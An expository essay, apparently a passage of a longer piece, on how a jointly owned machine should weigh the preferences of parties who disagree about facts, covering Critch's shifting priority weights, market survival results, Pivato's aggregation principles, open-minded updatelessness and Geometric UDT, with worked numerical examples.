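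Critch writes that the parties must agree to shifting weights or miss a Pareto improvement. This is true if one measures improvements by the parties' current beliefs, which is the standard the theorem assumes. Under a shared belief, the same mathematics gives fixed weights. The proof is therefore not an argument for judging deals by current beliefs, and Critch told Filan that he did not intend the result as a recommendation. He considered it partly a negative result, because he thought a machine built this way could treat the less accurate party badly.

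### Settling bets, or finding out what is right

Critch interprets the shifting weights in two ways. The first is that the machine settles bets. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Alice can offer to let the machine favour Bob's values if they don't appear, provided it favours hers if they do. If the two start with equal weights, the rule gives Alice 82% of the weight if the Horsemen appear and 11% if they don't. The machine adjusts the weights this way after every observation, so no further bet that it could settle would appeal to both of them.

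A bet can make a fact matter to someone who would otherwise have no use for it. Critch and Russell describe two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base any important decision on the answer, but whoever holds the stakes now needs to know it. The colour of the cake matters to the robot for the same reason. Critch and Russell expect contracts between people with different beliefs to contain hidden bets of this kind. They suggest that making the bets explicit could make contracts more attractive, as long as the losers still honour them.

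The second interpretation comes from a device in the proof, an imaginary hidden coin tossed before the machine starts. The coin has probability w₁ of landing heads. If it does, the world works as the first party believes and the first party's utility is the right one to pursue. If it lands tails, the same holds for the second party. A machine that maximised expected utility in this imaginary world would behave exactly like a Pareto optimal machine in the real one. In the conference version, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) identify the priority weights with the machine's probabilities for the coin. In the cake example, seeing red raises the probability of heads from 50% to 90%. The machine becomes more confident that Alice was right about the colour and, by the same amount, that Alice's wishes are the ones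 to satisfy.

This imaginary machine has a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, and still follows every unanimous preference of its owners. Hylland and Zeckhauser, and also Mongin, had shown that a group can't generally do this. The machine escapes their result because its utility depends on how the coin fell, much as Duffie's algebra could turn a difference in beliefs into a difference in what a dollar is worth in each state. So an AI that Dai's two AIs would both accept can be rational by the usual standard, but it has to act as if there were a fact, invented by its makers, about whose values are correct.

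Critch calls the coin a fiction and acknowledges that many people would consider it a mistake to mix facts and values this way. He adds that people often feel they can discover objective answers to moral questions by observing the world. He suggests that if someone's mind works roughly like a Pareto optimal compromise between several outlooks, a shift towards one set of values might feel like finding such an answer. This is a guess about psychology, and he offers no evidence for it.

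The second interpretation is a weak justification for the rule. A red cake is evidence that Alice predicts colours well, but it has no bearing on whether she deserves the cake. Predicting well and deserving the cake seem connected only because the imaginary coin ties each party's utility to that party's beliefs. If Alice and Bob had exchanged beliefs but kept their wishes, the same red cake would have been taken as evidence that Bob's wishes were the right ones. The justification would be stronger if people who predict well also tended to have better values, but the model does not assume this.

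### Honest reports and parties who stay

The rule also depends on the machine having the parties' real beliefs. Critch lists this among the unsolved problems, since a party might misreport its beliefs or exaggerate its BATNA to get a better deal. In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal, Bob reports his beliefs honestly, and Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the machine sees red, her weight becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, so she still gets the whole cake. If it sees green, her weight becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, which is just enough for half. By her real beliefs, she expects 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than an even split would give him.

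Bob has the same temptation.

| | Bob reports honestly | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice reports honestly** | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| **Alice claims 50%** | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Each does better by lying, whatever the other does, but if both lie, they get the even split and expect only 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma by their own beliefs, but by any shared belief the two liars are better off in total than an honest pair, because the liars no longer bet.

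A referee for NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper by Desai and colleagues, praised the rule for giving parties a reason to supply a model that explains the observations well. The rule does this to some extent, since a party that reports wild beliefs will lose weight under it. But as the cake example shows, the report that benefits a party most isn't always the honest one. Critch's theorem excludes lies by assuming that each party already knows what the other believes. Another referee doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work, even if they were willing.

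Desai and colleagues tried the rule in a small computer simulation in which a machine moves across a grid representing a frozen lake. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes one move in five slips to the wrong square. Each successful move therefore multiplies the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 1/0.8, or 1.25.

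When every move worked, the machine set off towards goal 2. After eight successful moves, which had multiplied the ratio by about 6, it turned and went to goal 1. In the slippery version, the first move failed. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero, and no later observation could have raised it. These runs confirm that the machine behaves as the theorem requires. They don't show whether people would accept such a machine, since both parties were only sets of numbers in the program.

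Desai and colleagues also studied when a losing party would realise it was losing, because it might then be tempted to stop cooperating. At each point along the machine's path, they estimated the reward the losing party could still expect by averaging 100 simulations based on its beliefs. The party that wanted goal 2 remained hopeful until the machine turned, when its expectations fell sharply. The party that wanted goal 1 could tell after a single slip that it would get nothing. In the model, neither party can respond, because they have no control over the machine once they have chosen its policy. Real owners usually keep some control, and Critch and Russell left that case to future work.

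## What happens when one side becomes better informed

In Critch's model, the machine keeps using the beliefs that the parties held when they built it. What the machine observes can change how much priority it gives each party, but nothing a party learns elsewhere changes what the machine does. A party that learns something before the deal can ask for different terms, but after the deal it gains priority only if the beliefs it signed with turn out to predict well.

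### Learning before the deal

Suppose Alice and Bob are about to choose a policy for the robot that divides the cake. Alice is 90% sure the robot will see red, while Bob starts at 10%. Alice's belief is more accurate, and better evidence moves Bob to 50% and later to 90%.

Many policies are Pareto optimal at each stage, so working out which one they would choose takes a theory of bargaining. The best known is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains:

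(Alice's expected utility − her fallback) × (Bob's expected utility − his fallback)

Each party's expected utility here is based on its current beliefs. The fallback, or BATNA, is what each party gets without a deal. Suppose the robot would then cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each of them.

When Bob is at 10%, the solution is the original bet, which gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour. Each expects 27, so the product is 7 × 7 = 49, which no other policy exceeds.

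When Bob thinks green has a 50% chance, the full bet is worth only 15 to him, so he would refuse it. The best policy still gives him the whole cake if the robot sees green. If it sees red, the robot gives Alice the whole cake with some probability a and otherwise cuts it in half.

- Alice expects 0.9 × (30a + 20(1 − a)) = 18 + 9a, a gain of 9a − 2.
- Bob expects 0.5 × 20(1 − a) + 0.5 × 30 = 25 − 10a, a gain of 5 − 10a.
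- The product (9a − 2)(5 − 10a) is largest when a = 65/180, or about 36%.

Alice then expects 21.25 and Bob about 21.4. But the robot will see red 90% of the time, so on average Bob gets 0.9 × 20 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 30 ≈ 14.5.

When Bob reaches 90%, he and Alice agree. No policy can give both of them more than 20, so they keep the even split.

| Bob's belief in red | Bob expects, by his own belief | Bob gets, by the accurate belief | Alice gets, by the accurate belief | Total, by the accurate belief |
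|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| 50% | 21.4 | 14.5 | 21.25 | 35.75 |
| 90% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

As Bob learns more, the deal's value to him falls from 27 to 20 if we measure it by his beliefs at each stage. This comparison is misleading because his beliefs change between the two measurements. Once informed, he values the original bet at 3 and is glad he didn't sign it. If we use the accurate belief for both measurements, the deal's value to him rises from 3 to 20.

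The pattern also holds if both get nothing without a deal. Bob would then expect 27, 22.5 and 20 by his own beliefs, and get 3, 16.5 and 20 by the accurate one. But learning a little may not help him. With the even split as the fallback, the solution remains the full bet until Bob's belief in red passes about 22%. If he moves from 10% to 20%, he expects 24 instead of 27, and still gets 3 by the accurate belief.

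Alice loses 7 when Bob learns the truth, because much of her gain from the bet came from his mistake. So she has a reason to keep her evidence to herself.

### Being proved right after the deal

Suppose instead that two parties have already built a machine that initially gives them equal priority weights. The machine observes a series of flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One party believes this, while the other believes the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

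After 60 heads in 100 flips, the ratio is 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5 to 1. After 300 heads in 500 flips, it is about 23,600 to 1. By then, a disagreement of ten percentage points about a coin has given one party almost complete control of the machine's decisions, including those unrelated to the coin.

The logarithmic score explains this speed. A forecast's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. With 60% heads, the first party averages 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.673 per flip and the second averages ln 0.5 = −0.693, a difference of 0.0201. Because the rule multiplies each party's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, the scores add up over the flips. At these averages, the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's after n flips is e raised to the power 0.0201n, which doubles about every 34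 flips.

The party that believes the coin is fair expects to outscore its rival by an average of 0.0204 per flip, so it also expects to end up in control. Both parties are therefore happy to sign.

Over a small number of flips, the rule can shift weight towards the less accurate party by chance. This happens whenever fewer than about 55% of the flips are heads, which has a 37% chance over 10 flips, 18% over 100 and 1.3% over 500. A machine that makes its most important decision early may therefore favour the less accurate party.

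A party can also sign a deal with beliefs that allow for learning. For example, the second party might start by considering every possible bias of the coin equally likely and revise its estimate after each flip. Or it might think there is a 50% chance that the coin is fair and a 50% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time. The table shows how far the first party's weight exceeds the second's in each case.

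| What the second party believes | After 60 heads in 100 | After 300 heads in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is certainly fair | 7.5 to 1 | 23,600 to 1 |
| Any bias is equally likely | 8.2 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Either fair or 60% heads, with equal chances | 1.8 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The party with no opinion about the bias does slightly worse than the stubborn one over the first 100 flips, because many of its early predictions are poor. By 500 flips, learning has kept it from losing nearly all its weight, though its weight is still slowly falling. The party that considers only two possibilities never falls further behind than 2 to 1. So a party that expects to learn loses much less, if its prior allows for the truth and the machine receives the evidence.

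In the frozen-lake simulation by Desai and colleagues, one party believed that every move would work and the other believed that one in five would slip. The same arithmetic applies, but the weights shift faster. Each successful move raised the logarithm of the weight ratio by 0.223, about as much as eleven average flips of the coin. Desai and colleagues used a small grid from a standard collection of test problems, in which the machine always knew its position, and calculated a single policy in advance.

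Under that policy, the machine switched goals after eight successes, which would sometimes be a mistake. On a lake where each move has a one-in-five chance of slipping, there is a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of eight successes in a row, after which the machine would head for the goal of the party that was wrong about the ice. A later slip would send it back if there were time. Desai and colleagues describe one run on each kind of lake, so their results illustrate the rule but don't measure how often it makes this mistake. Their referees asked for more experiments and complained that the grid had very few states.

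### The same rule in markets

Economists had studied a close relative of this rule long before anyone applied it to machines. Robert Wilson, who later bet on the contents of the pillow, published *The Theory of Syndicates* in 1968. It deals with groups whose members share an uncertain income and may disagree about the odds. Let cᵢ be what member i receives in state s, and let uᵢ′(cᵢ) be the extra utility that member i would get from one more dollar there. If each member prefers more even payments to riskier ones, an efficient division satisfies

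w₁P₁(s)u₁′(c₁) = w₂P₂(s)u₂′(c₂)

in every state where both receive something. If the left side were larger, giving the first member slightly more in that state and the second slightly less would raise the weighted sum of their expected utilities. The weights here are the same w₁P₁ and w₂P₂ as in Critch's rule. If utility is the logarithm of income, an extra dollar is worth 1/cᵢ, so the members' incomes are in the same ratio as their weights. Two people who divided $100 this way would give the one who believed the coin was fair about $12 after the 100 flips, and less than half a cent after the 500.

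Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) use this condition in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* to show that if two people assign different probabilities to some sequence of events, no division that leaves both with something can be Pareto optimal under their current beliefs and also under any shared belief. Under current beliefs, the ratio of their marginal utilities has to change as P₁/P₂ changes. Under a shared belief, the probabilities cancel out, so that ratio has to be the same in every state.

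Complete markets produce the same pattern without anyone planning it. In a complete market, people can buy a claim on every possible event, which pays out only if that event happens. People who think an event is more likely buy claims on it from people who think it is less likely. In 2000, Alvaro Sandroni proved that, among equally patient traders, those with persistently worse predictions lose nearly all their wealth to those with accurate ones. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any Pareto optimal division, where a trader's long-run survival depends entirely on beliefs and patience.

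Attitudes to risk still affect how quickly the loser's share shrinks. If the two people in the coin example had the utility function −1/c, which makes them more averse to risk than the logarithm does, their incomes would be in the ratio of the square roots of their weights. The loser would have about 27% of the total after 100 flips instead of 12%, but that share would still fall to almost nothing with enough flips.

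Patience can outweigh accuracy. Suppose the accurate person counts each period's utility at 95% of the previous period's, and the other person counts it at 98%. Impatience then lowers the accurate person's relative position by about 3% per flip, which is more than the 2% gained from better predictions, so the person who is wrong about the coin ends up with nearly everything. The market therefore rewards accuracy only if traders are about equally patient.

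Blume and Easley also find that equally patient traders who learn by Bayesian updating survive if their priors give the truth positive probability. Among traders who must estimate quantities, those with more to estimate lose out to those with fewer. The coin table shows both effects. The party that chooses between two possibilities keeps a third of the weight, while the one that estimates the bias from scratch slowly loses to a rival that knows it.

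These conclusions depend on complete markets. Blume and Easley show that when some claims aren't available, so that traders can't make every bet, a trader with worse beliefs may survive. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) study traders who can each use only some of the available assets. If the traders have the same correct beliefs and equal patience, and their sets of assets are nested, they all survive despite their limited access.

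Real traders can also learn from prices. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* models traders who revise their beliefs towards the market price. In the model, taking part in the market makes traders more accurate, and the price becomes more accurate than the best individual trader. Critch's machine has no equivalent, because it keeps using the beliefs that the parties brought to the deal and updates them only on its own observations.

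Critch's theorem extends the market results, which concern income that people can divide and spend separately, with utilities that add up over time. It also covers decisions that nobody can divide, such as which goal a robot should walk to, and the parties can have any preferences over whole histories. The theorem doesn't require assets or prices. A policy can depend on anything the machine observes, so choosing one can have the same effect as opening a complete market in bets on those observations. The party that loses these bets gives up influence over future decisions rather than money, which could matter more than a trading loss if the machine controls most of what the parties care about.

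### A case for limiting the bets

Blume and colleagues use simulations to test whether limits on markets could protect people with mistaken beliefs. Two traders share a total income of 1 each year. Chance decides who gets two thirds and who gets one third, so each has a good reason to buy insurance from the other. In the main example, the two outcomes are equally likely. The first trader knows this, but the second thinks he has a 55% chance of getting the smaller share.

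In a complete market, the second trader buys too many claims that pay out in his bad years. His consumption falls on average from 0.493 to 0.432 over 100 years, and he builds up debts worth about three years of average income. He believes he has been unlucky and will eventually own almost everything. His welfare loss under the correct probabilities is equivalent to a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption, compared with a world where both traders knew those probabilities.

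The simulations compare this market with three alternatives. In the first, people can only save or borrow through a bond that pays the same amount whatever happens. The second keeps all the claims but limits borrowing to two years of average income. The third also keeps all the claims, but taxes trades and has a much looser borrowing limit. Each market's score is the welfare of its worse-off trader in the worst case, when both traders' beliefs can lie anywhere from 45% to 55%. Each trader scores −2 when both know that the chance is 50%.

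| Market | True chance is 50% | True chance is anywhere from 45% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Complete market | −2.139 | −2.545 |
| Bonds only | −2.011 | −2.084 |
| Tight borrowing limit | −2.083 | −2.121 |
| Tax on trades | −2.079 | −2.234 |

All three restrictions raise the worst case. In the right-hand column, moving from complete markets to bonds alone is worth as much to the worse-off trader as a permanent 22% rise in consumption. The planner doesn't have to know which trader is right. In the example, the best borrowing limit is 36% of a year's average income, just above the 33% that the traders would borrow for insurance if they agreed on the odds. This limit allows nearly all the insurance and blocks most of the bets.

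This argument for limits is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the worst case. If everyone's beliefs lie between 49% and 51%, complete markets do better, because allowing only bonds prevents useful insurance and there is little betting to stop. In a version with a tighter limit on borrowing through bonds, Blume and colleagues find that for more than half of the combinations of beliefs, moving to bonds helps one trader and harms the other, even when judged by the true probabilities. In the main example, the trader who knows the odds scores −1.947 in the complete market and −2.004 with bonds, so she would have good reason to oppose the restriction.

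Blume and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration and say that real policy would need a more realistic model. They consider the main limitation to be that the restrictions in their model don't affect how much people produce. In reality, a limit on borrowing might stop someone from starting a business.

Parties who jointly own a machine could set a similar limit, for example by agreeing that nobody's priority weight will ever fall below 20%. In the coin example, this would stop the ratio at 4 to 1 instead of 23,600 to 1. The parties might still reject the floor when they sign, because each expects the other to need it. One of the referees for Desai and colleagues doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since in practice they often prefer a fairer deal. If so, some parties would accept the floor even though both currently believed another policy would be better for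 them.

### What the rule does not reward

Critch's rule rewards only predictions of what the machine observes. Suppose two people own a farming robot with a thermometer. One predicts the daily temperature very well. The other has good evidence that a pesticide will poison the well in twenty years, but the robot has no sensor for this and will stop working long before then. Each day, the robot gives more weight to the first owner's preferences and less to the second's, even though the second is right about the well. A high weight is therefore not a sign of good judgment about everything the robot does.

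The number of observations matters too. Because the parties are willing to bet on everything, five hundred coin flips can outweigh a single observation that tests a party's most important belief, even if the flips have no other bearing on the robot's work.

The theorem also assumes that the parties have nothing left to learn from each other. Two people who still disagree about a coin after sharing everything they know meet this condition, but they wouldn't if one had secretly flipped the coin a thousand times. The other should then wonder why their partner is so keen for the coin to determine who controls the machine, just as a buyer should wonder why someone who has seen a drill result wants to sell.

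### Trading information for priority weight

Critch lists this kind of private information as an open problem. If Alice knows Bob has seen something she hasn't, she would like to use what he knows, and he might share it if she accepted a lower priority weight. Critch and Russell suggest that future work should help parties share information in exchange for a change in their weights. The parties would then either come to agree or reach a lasting disagreement to which the theorem applies.

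In a simple example of such a trade, Alice and Bob own a robot that plants one field. Each one's utility is the logarithm of their share of the harvest, so their shares are proportional to their priority weights. Without a weather forecast, the robot plants a mixture that yields 100, and with equal weights each gets 50. Bob has a reliable forecast that would let the robot plant the right crop and harvest 150. Alice would be better off with the forecast at any weight above one third, because a third of 150 is the 50 she gets without it. If she agreed to a weight of 40%, she would get 60 and Bob would get 90.

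Bob would gain from sharing the forecast even at equal weights, when each would get 75. He may still hold out for extra weight, and Alice can't easily tell how much the forecast is worth until she has heard it. Once she has, she no longer needs to give him the extra weight. She could promise it in advance, but then Bob could accept it and give her a useless forecast.

The trade is harder still when the parties' interests conflict, because the party that most needs the information may be the least willing to give anything up for it. In the cake example, Alice knows that the robot will probably see red, and telling Bob would reduce her expected utility from 27 to 20. The robot could compensate her by giving her the whole cake 70% of the time and half of it otherwise, whatever colour it sees. She would still expect 27, and Bob would expect 6 instead of the 3 that the bet really gives him on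 average. But Bob thinks red has only a 10% chance, so he expects 27 from the bet and sees no reason to accept less in exchange for information about the colour. If Alice tells him before he agrees to compensate her, he can insist on his fallback of 20.

When MIRI announced Critch's result, it said that it wasn't clear how to carry out such trades in practice. Critch suggests one possible approach. Each party states what it would believe given each belief the other might hold, and a mathematical procedure then looks for a pair of beliefs that neither party would change after seeing the other's.

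For example, suppose Alice and Bob each trust the other's judgment as much as their own, so each settles halfway between their own original estimate and whatever the other now believes. Alice started at 90% red and Bob at 10%. Their beliefs are stable only at about 63% for Alice and 37% for Bob. They still disagree, but not enough to make betting the cake worthwhile, since each would expect 19 from the bet and would get 20 from an even split.

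The procedure can also fail to give a single answer. If Alice and Bob each defer completely to the other, they could both settle on 10%, both on 90%, or both on any other number, and Critch gives no rule for choosing among these outcomes.

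## Judging by later beliefs, and what it costs to wait for them

Alice and Bob stop wanting to bet on the cake once each gives enough weight to the other's opinion, and more evidence often has the same effect. An outsider could therefore count only the agreements that remain after the parties have learned more.

### Agreement that survives learning

Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, proposes a rule of this kind for a planner. In the model, the facts unfold over time as a random process, such as a long series of coin flips. People hold different beliefs about the laws governing the process and update those beliefs by Bayes' rule as results come in. The "eventual Pareto" principle requires the planner to follow a unanimous preference only if it is stable in the long run.

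Suppose a coin lands on its favoured side two-thirds of the time. Ann is 90% sure that it favours heads, and Bob is 90% sure that it favours tails. Ann gives heads a chance of about 63% on any flip and Bob gives it 37%, so both would like to bet a dollar at even odds on some flip far in the future. As they watch the earlier flips, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads and each tail halves them. Once heads are four ahead, Bob thinks the coin probably favours heads and no longer wants the bet, and the same happens to Ann if tails are four ahead. One side will eventually pull far ahead and stay there, so either Ann or Bob will stop wanting the bet for good, and the planner can ignore their current agreement.

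An agreement to share risks can still appeal to both parties after they see the same evidence. If two people's incomes depend on later flips in opposite ways, they can still want to insure each other after learning which way the coin leans, because the outcome of each flip is still uncertain.

Pivato proves that a planner who follows the principle must be a utilitarian and add up people's utilities with fixed priority weights. Unlike Critch's machine, Pivato's planner can refuse bets, so good forecasting doesn't make anyone's welfare count for more.

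The principle barely restricts the planner's own beliefs, which only have to meet a weak compatibility condition. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, describe this condition as, roughly, some overlap between the possibilities that the different beliefs leave open. A planner watching the coin could start 99% sure of either answer. But if Ann had ruled out a coin that favours tails, and Bob one that favours heads, no number of flips could make them agree.

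In the land example, the principle allows the planner to ignore that both parties want the sale, but it doesn't specify how likely ore is. Pivato and Tchouante consider this omission an advantage. Choosing a group's beliefs is a question of evidence and choosing its priority weights is a question of ethics, and they see no reason why one theorem should settle both. That is a fair point, but anyone who wants to judge the sale by more accurate beliefs still has to find them elsewhere.

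The long run may also be of little help, because the sale of a single plot doesn't come with an endless series of results, and even endless evidence may not bring people to agree. *Dimensionality and Disagreement* presents a model in which people learn about several things at once, and the same information can push their beliefs permanently apart. Evidence can also fail to settle a question. Suppose a surveyor reports ore under 80% of the plots in a district. Perhaps 80% of them have ore, or only 20% do and the surveyor has swapped the labels. Both explanations predict the same reports, so two people who start with different views about the labels will never agree by reading more reports.

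### Odds that almost everyone accepts

Pivato and Tchouante avoid the wait by looking for questions on which people with very different beliefs already give almost the same odds. They use an idea that Henri Poincaré used to explain why it is reasonable to assign particular odds to a roulette wheel's results without knowing exactly how the wheel produces them.

Suppose a vein of ore crosses a ridge one kilometre long. The seller thinks the western end is the most likely place, with the likelihood falling steadily to zero at the eastern end. The buyer thinks the reverse. They measure the vein's position from the western end and ask four questions about it.

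| Question | Seller's probability | Buyer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Is the vein in the eastern half? | 25% | 75% |
| Is the hundreds digit of the distance in metres odd? | 45% | 55% |
| Is the tens digit odd? | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Is the units digit odd? | 49.95% | 50.05% |

The finer the question, the less their views about the ridge matter. Pivato and Tchouante call a series of such questions almost-objectively uncertain if the probability of each answer approaches the same limit for every belief in a given set. The limit can be any probability. For instance, if an option depends on whether a fine digit is 0, everyone puts the chance at about 10%.

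Their principle applies only to options that depend on questions of this sort. If everyone else prefers one such option to another, the planner must not have the opposite preference. Under further technical conditions, a planner satisfies the principle exactly when the planner's utility is a weighted sum of everyone else's, with some weights possibly zero. Harsanyi's proof needed lotteries with agreed odds, and the fine digits can be used to construct them even among people who disagree about almost everything else. If the planner's utility were not a weighted sum, there would be two such lotteries that everyone else ranks one way and the planner ranks the other.

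Choices between such lotteries contain no information about where anybody thinks the vein is, so the principle cannot restrict the planner's beliefs. Private information hardly affects the principle either. Someone who learns that the vein is in the eastern half still gives an odd units digit a chance of about one half. In the urn example, by contrast, two people agreed on a probability only because each had seen a different ball. The new principle also works when beliefs do not overlap, a case the eventual Pareto principle does not allow.

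Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate principle for the group's beliefs, covering options with only two possible outcomes that everyone ranks in the same order. Under this principle, if everyone has a single probability for each event, the group's beliefs must be a weighted average of its members' beliefs. This brings back the trouble with averaging, since the weights have to change as evidence arrives. But a group can adopt the principle about welfare and reject the one about beliefs. In an earlier draft, Pivato and Tchouante (2022) also extend some of their results to people for whom an outcome's value depends on the state of the world, which is the possibility Duffie based his objection on.

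### When beliefs change through thought

Bayes' rule tells people how to revise the probability of a possibility they have already considered, but it is less clear what they should do when they think of a new one. Suppose the seller of the plot has considered only ore and bare rock, with probabilities of 10% and 90%, and then realises that there might be gas. The seller never gave gas a probability, so there isn't one for Bayes' rule to revise.

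*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, states that this kind of revision is not Bayesian updating. The seller has to choose a new prior that covers more possibilities. One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities. If gas gets 20%, ore falls to 8% and bare rock to 72%, so their ratio stays at one to nine. But the proposal doesn't determine what probability gas should get. Its critics add that a new possibility can be a reason to change the old ratio, for example if gas usually occurs near ore.

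According to Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, philosophers have no satisfactory account of how beliefs should change when someone becomes aware of new possibilities. He finds that the arguments for updating on evidence support several different rules when applied to new possibilities. de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that no new theory is needed because the orthodox Bayesian view can accommodate new possibilities well. The dispute matters for judging deals because "later beliefs" may not pick out a single set of probabilities. Two people who start with the same prior and read the same drill result should reach the same belief. But if they go away and think, they may come back with different lists of possibilities, and there is no agreed rule for which list to use or when to stop thinking.

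Macé and colleagues study this problem for agents that plan ahead. An updateless agent uses its prior to choose a plan that covers every observation it might make, and keeps to that plan even if a different choice later looks better. Critch's machine also works this way. When it thinks of a new possibility, a closed-minded updateless agent keeps its plan, while an open-minded one revises its prior and reconsiders which plan it should have chosen at the start.

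Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Alice's opponent predicts her plan perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Her best plan against a normal opponent is never to swerve, because the opponent will foresee this and swerve. Then the opponent fails to swerve, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve, whatever she does. Suppose she now thinks she should have given such drivers a prior probability of c. The plan never to swerve then had an expected value of −10c, and a plan to swerve if the opponent didn't had an expected value of −1, so she should have planned to swerve if c is above 10%.

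A closed-minded Alice crashes into a crazy driver because she hadn't thought of crazy drivers when she made her plan. An open-minded Alice avoids the crash, but a normal opponent can exploit her. He keeps going because he knows this will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always choose the plan that is best by the revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer to accept the risk.

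The open-minded standard gives a useful meaning to "more accurate beliefs" when one judges a contract. Under this standard, the right terms are those a party should have accepted given the evidence it had then and the possibilities it knows about now. Unlike hindsight, this excludes how things turned out. The standard's weakness also applies to contracts, because a party that wants to escape one has a reason to raise new possibilities that would make the other side reconsider.

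Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, gives a reason to trust later beliefs despite this, which is that people can expect their future beliefs to be more accurate without knowing what those beliefs will be, just as Alice can trust Bob's better-informed opinion before she hears it. In Demski's example, an AI's makers want it to plan from their own prior, which they have narrowed down to two candidates. They can't tell which is correct, but the AI will be able to. If planning from an even mixture of the two would be disastrous when judged by the correct one, the makers would want the AI to find out which is correct and switch to it.

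### Bargaining between hypotheses

A year later, *Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) proposed a way to combine early planning with later learning. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. Dai also gave the example of the two AIs that refused to merge over the alien safe. Demski treats the agent's hypotheses about what it should value as if they were parties to a negotiation.

Suppose people value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability. They build a machine that will fill the universe with one or the other, and within three seconds it will determine which they value. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, a universe of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. The best plan is to make whatever people turn out to value, which has an expected utility of 95.

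The answer changes if, under each hypothesis, people also care about what the machine would have done had the other hypothesis been true. For example, if people value rainbows, they also want the machine to be one that would have made rainbows even if they had valued puppies.

| Plan | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
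| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A machine that plans only from its prior will always make rainbows, even after it learns that people value puppies. Geometric UDT instead applies the Nash bargaining solution to the two hypotheses. The fallback is the policy of an ordinary agent that updates on what it learns, which here means making whatever people value. No policy scores higher than this under one hypothesis without scoring lower under the other, so the bargaining solution is the same as the fallback, with scores of 100 and 90.

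In other cases, the hypotheses can all gain by trading. Each still does at least as well, by its own measure, as it would if the agent acted on its later beliefs. Demski's fallback therefore treats the result of acting on later beliefs as a minimum that a plan made in advance can improve on. The resulting policy maximises expected utility under some prior, but that prior reflects the bargain and may differ from the agent's actual beliefs.

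The method has a serious weakness when two hypotheses about what people value assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. Any gain under one is a loss under the other, so the product of gains that the Nash solution maximises can't rise above zero, and the method can't distinguish the fallback from an outcome that is better under every other hypothesis. Demski adds that if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no mutual improvement is possible. A commenter objected that always making rainbows is the right answer in the second version, because the value of an outcome under either hypothesis doesn't depend on which one is true, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski accepts this if the even odds describe what people want. If they describe people's uncertainty about what they really value, he thinks the machine should not risk completely ignoring their true values.

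### How information can destroy insurance

Making the parties wait for better beliefs relies on their still being able to make a worthwhile deal once they have them. In 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public information can make insurance impossible, just as the drill results would have ruled out the neighbours' pact to share the value of their plots.

An example from Forethought's essay on early agreements shows how much can be lost by waiting. Two people face two equally likely states of the world. The first will have 100 in state 1 and 25 in state 2, and the second will have the reverse. Each person's utility is the square root of what they have, so without a deal each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If they agree now to share equally, each is sure to have 62.5, which gives a utility of about 7.91.

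If somebody announces the true state before they sign, whoever is about to receive 100 refuses to share. Before the announcement, each had an even chance of being that person, so it lowers each one's expected utility from 7.91 to 7.5, even though it is free and perfectly accurate. Both would have paid to delay it by a day.

Partial information about the state reduces the surplus from a deal without eliminating it. Each person values the original gamble the same as a sure 56.25, so together they would accept 112.5 of the 125 they have to share, leaving a surplus of 12.5. If a forecast raises the chance of state 1 to 80%, the first person needs 81 and the second needs 36. The surplus falls to 8, and the first person rejects an even split. If they know the state for certain, there is no surplus.

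The harm comes from learning before both parties sign, since a later announcement can't undo the deal. Information can also be worth more than the insurance it destroys. A weather forecast that lets two farmers plant the right crop may be worth having even if it ends their agreement to share the harvest. Anyone who recommends waiting has to compare the value of the information with the value of the lost insurance.

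### Two powers that might win everything

Forethought applies the same reasoning to deals that people could make before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI might improve extremely fast. In its main example, the United States and China have an equal chance of gaining an advantage large enough to take control of almost all future resources. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1.

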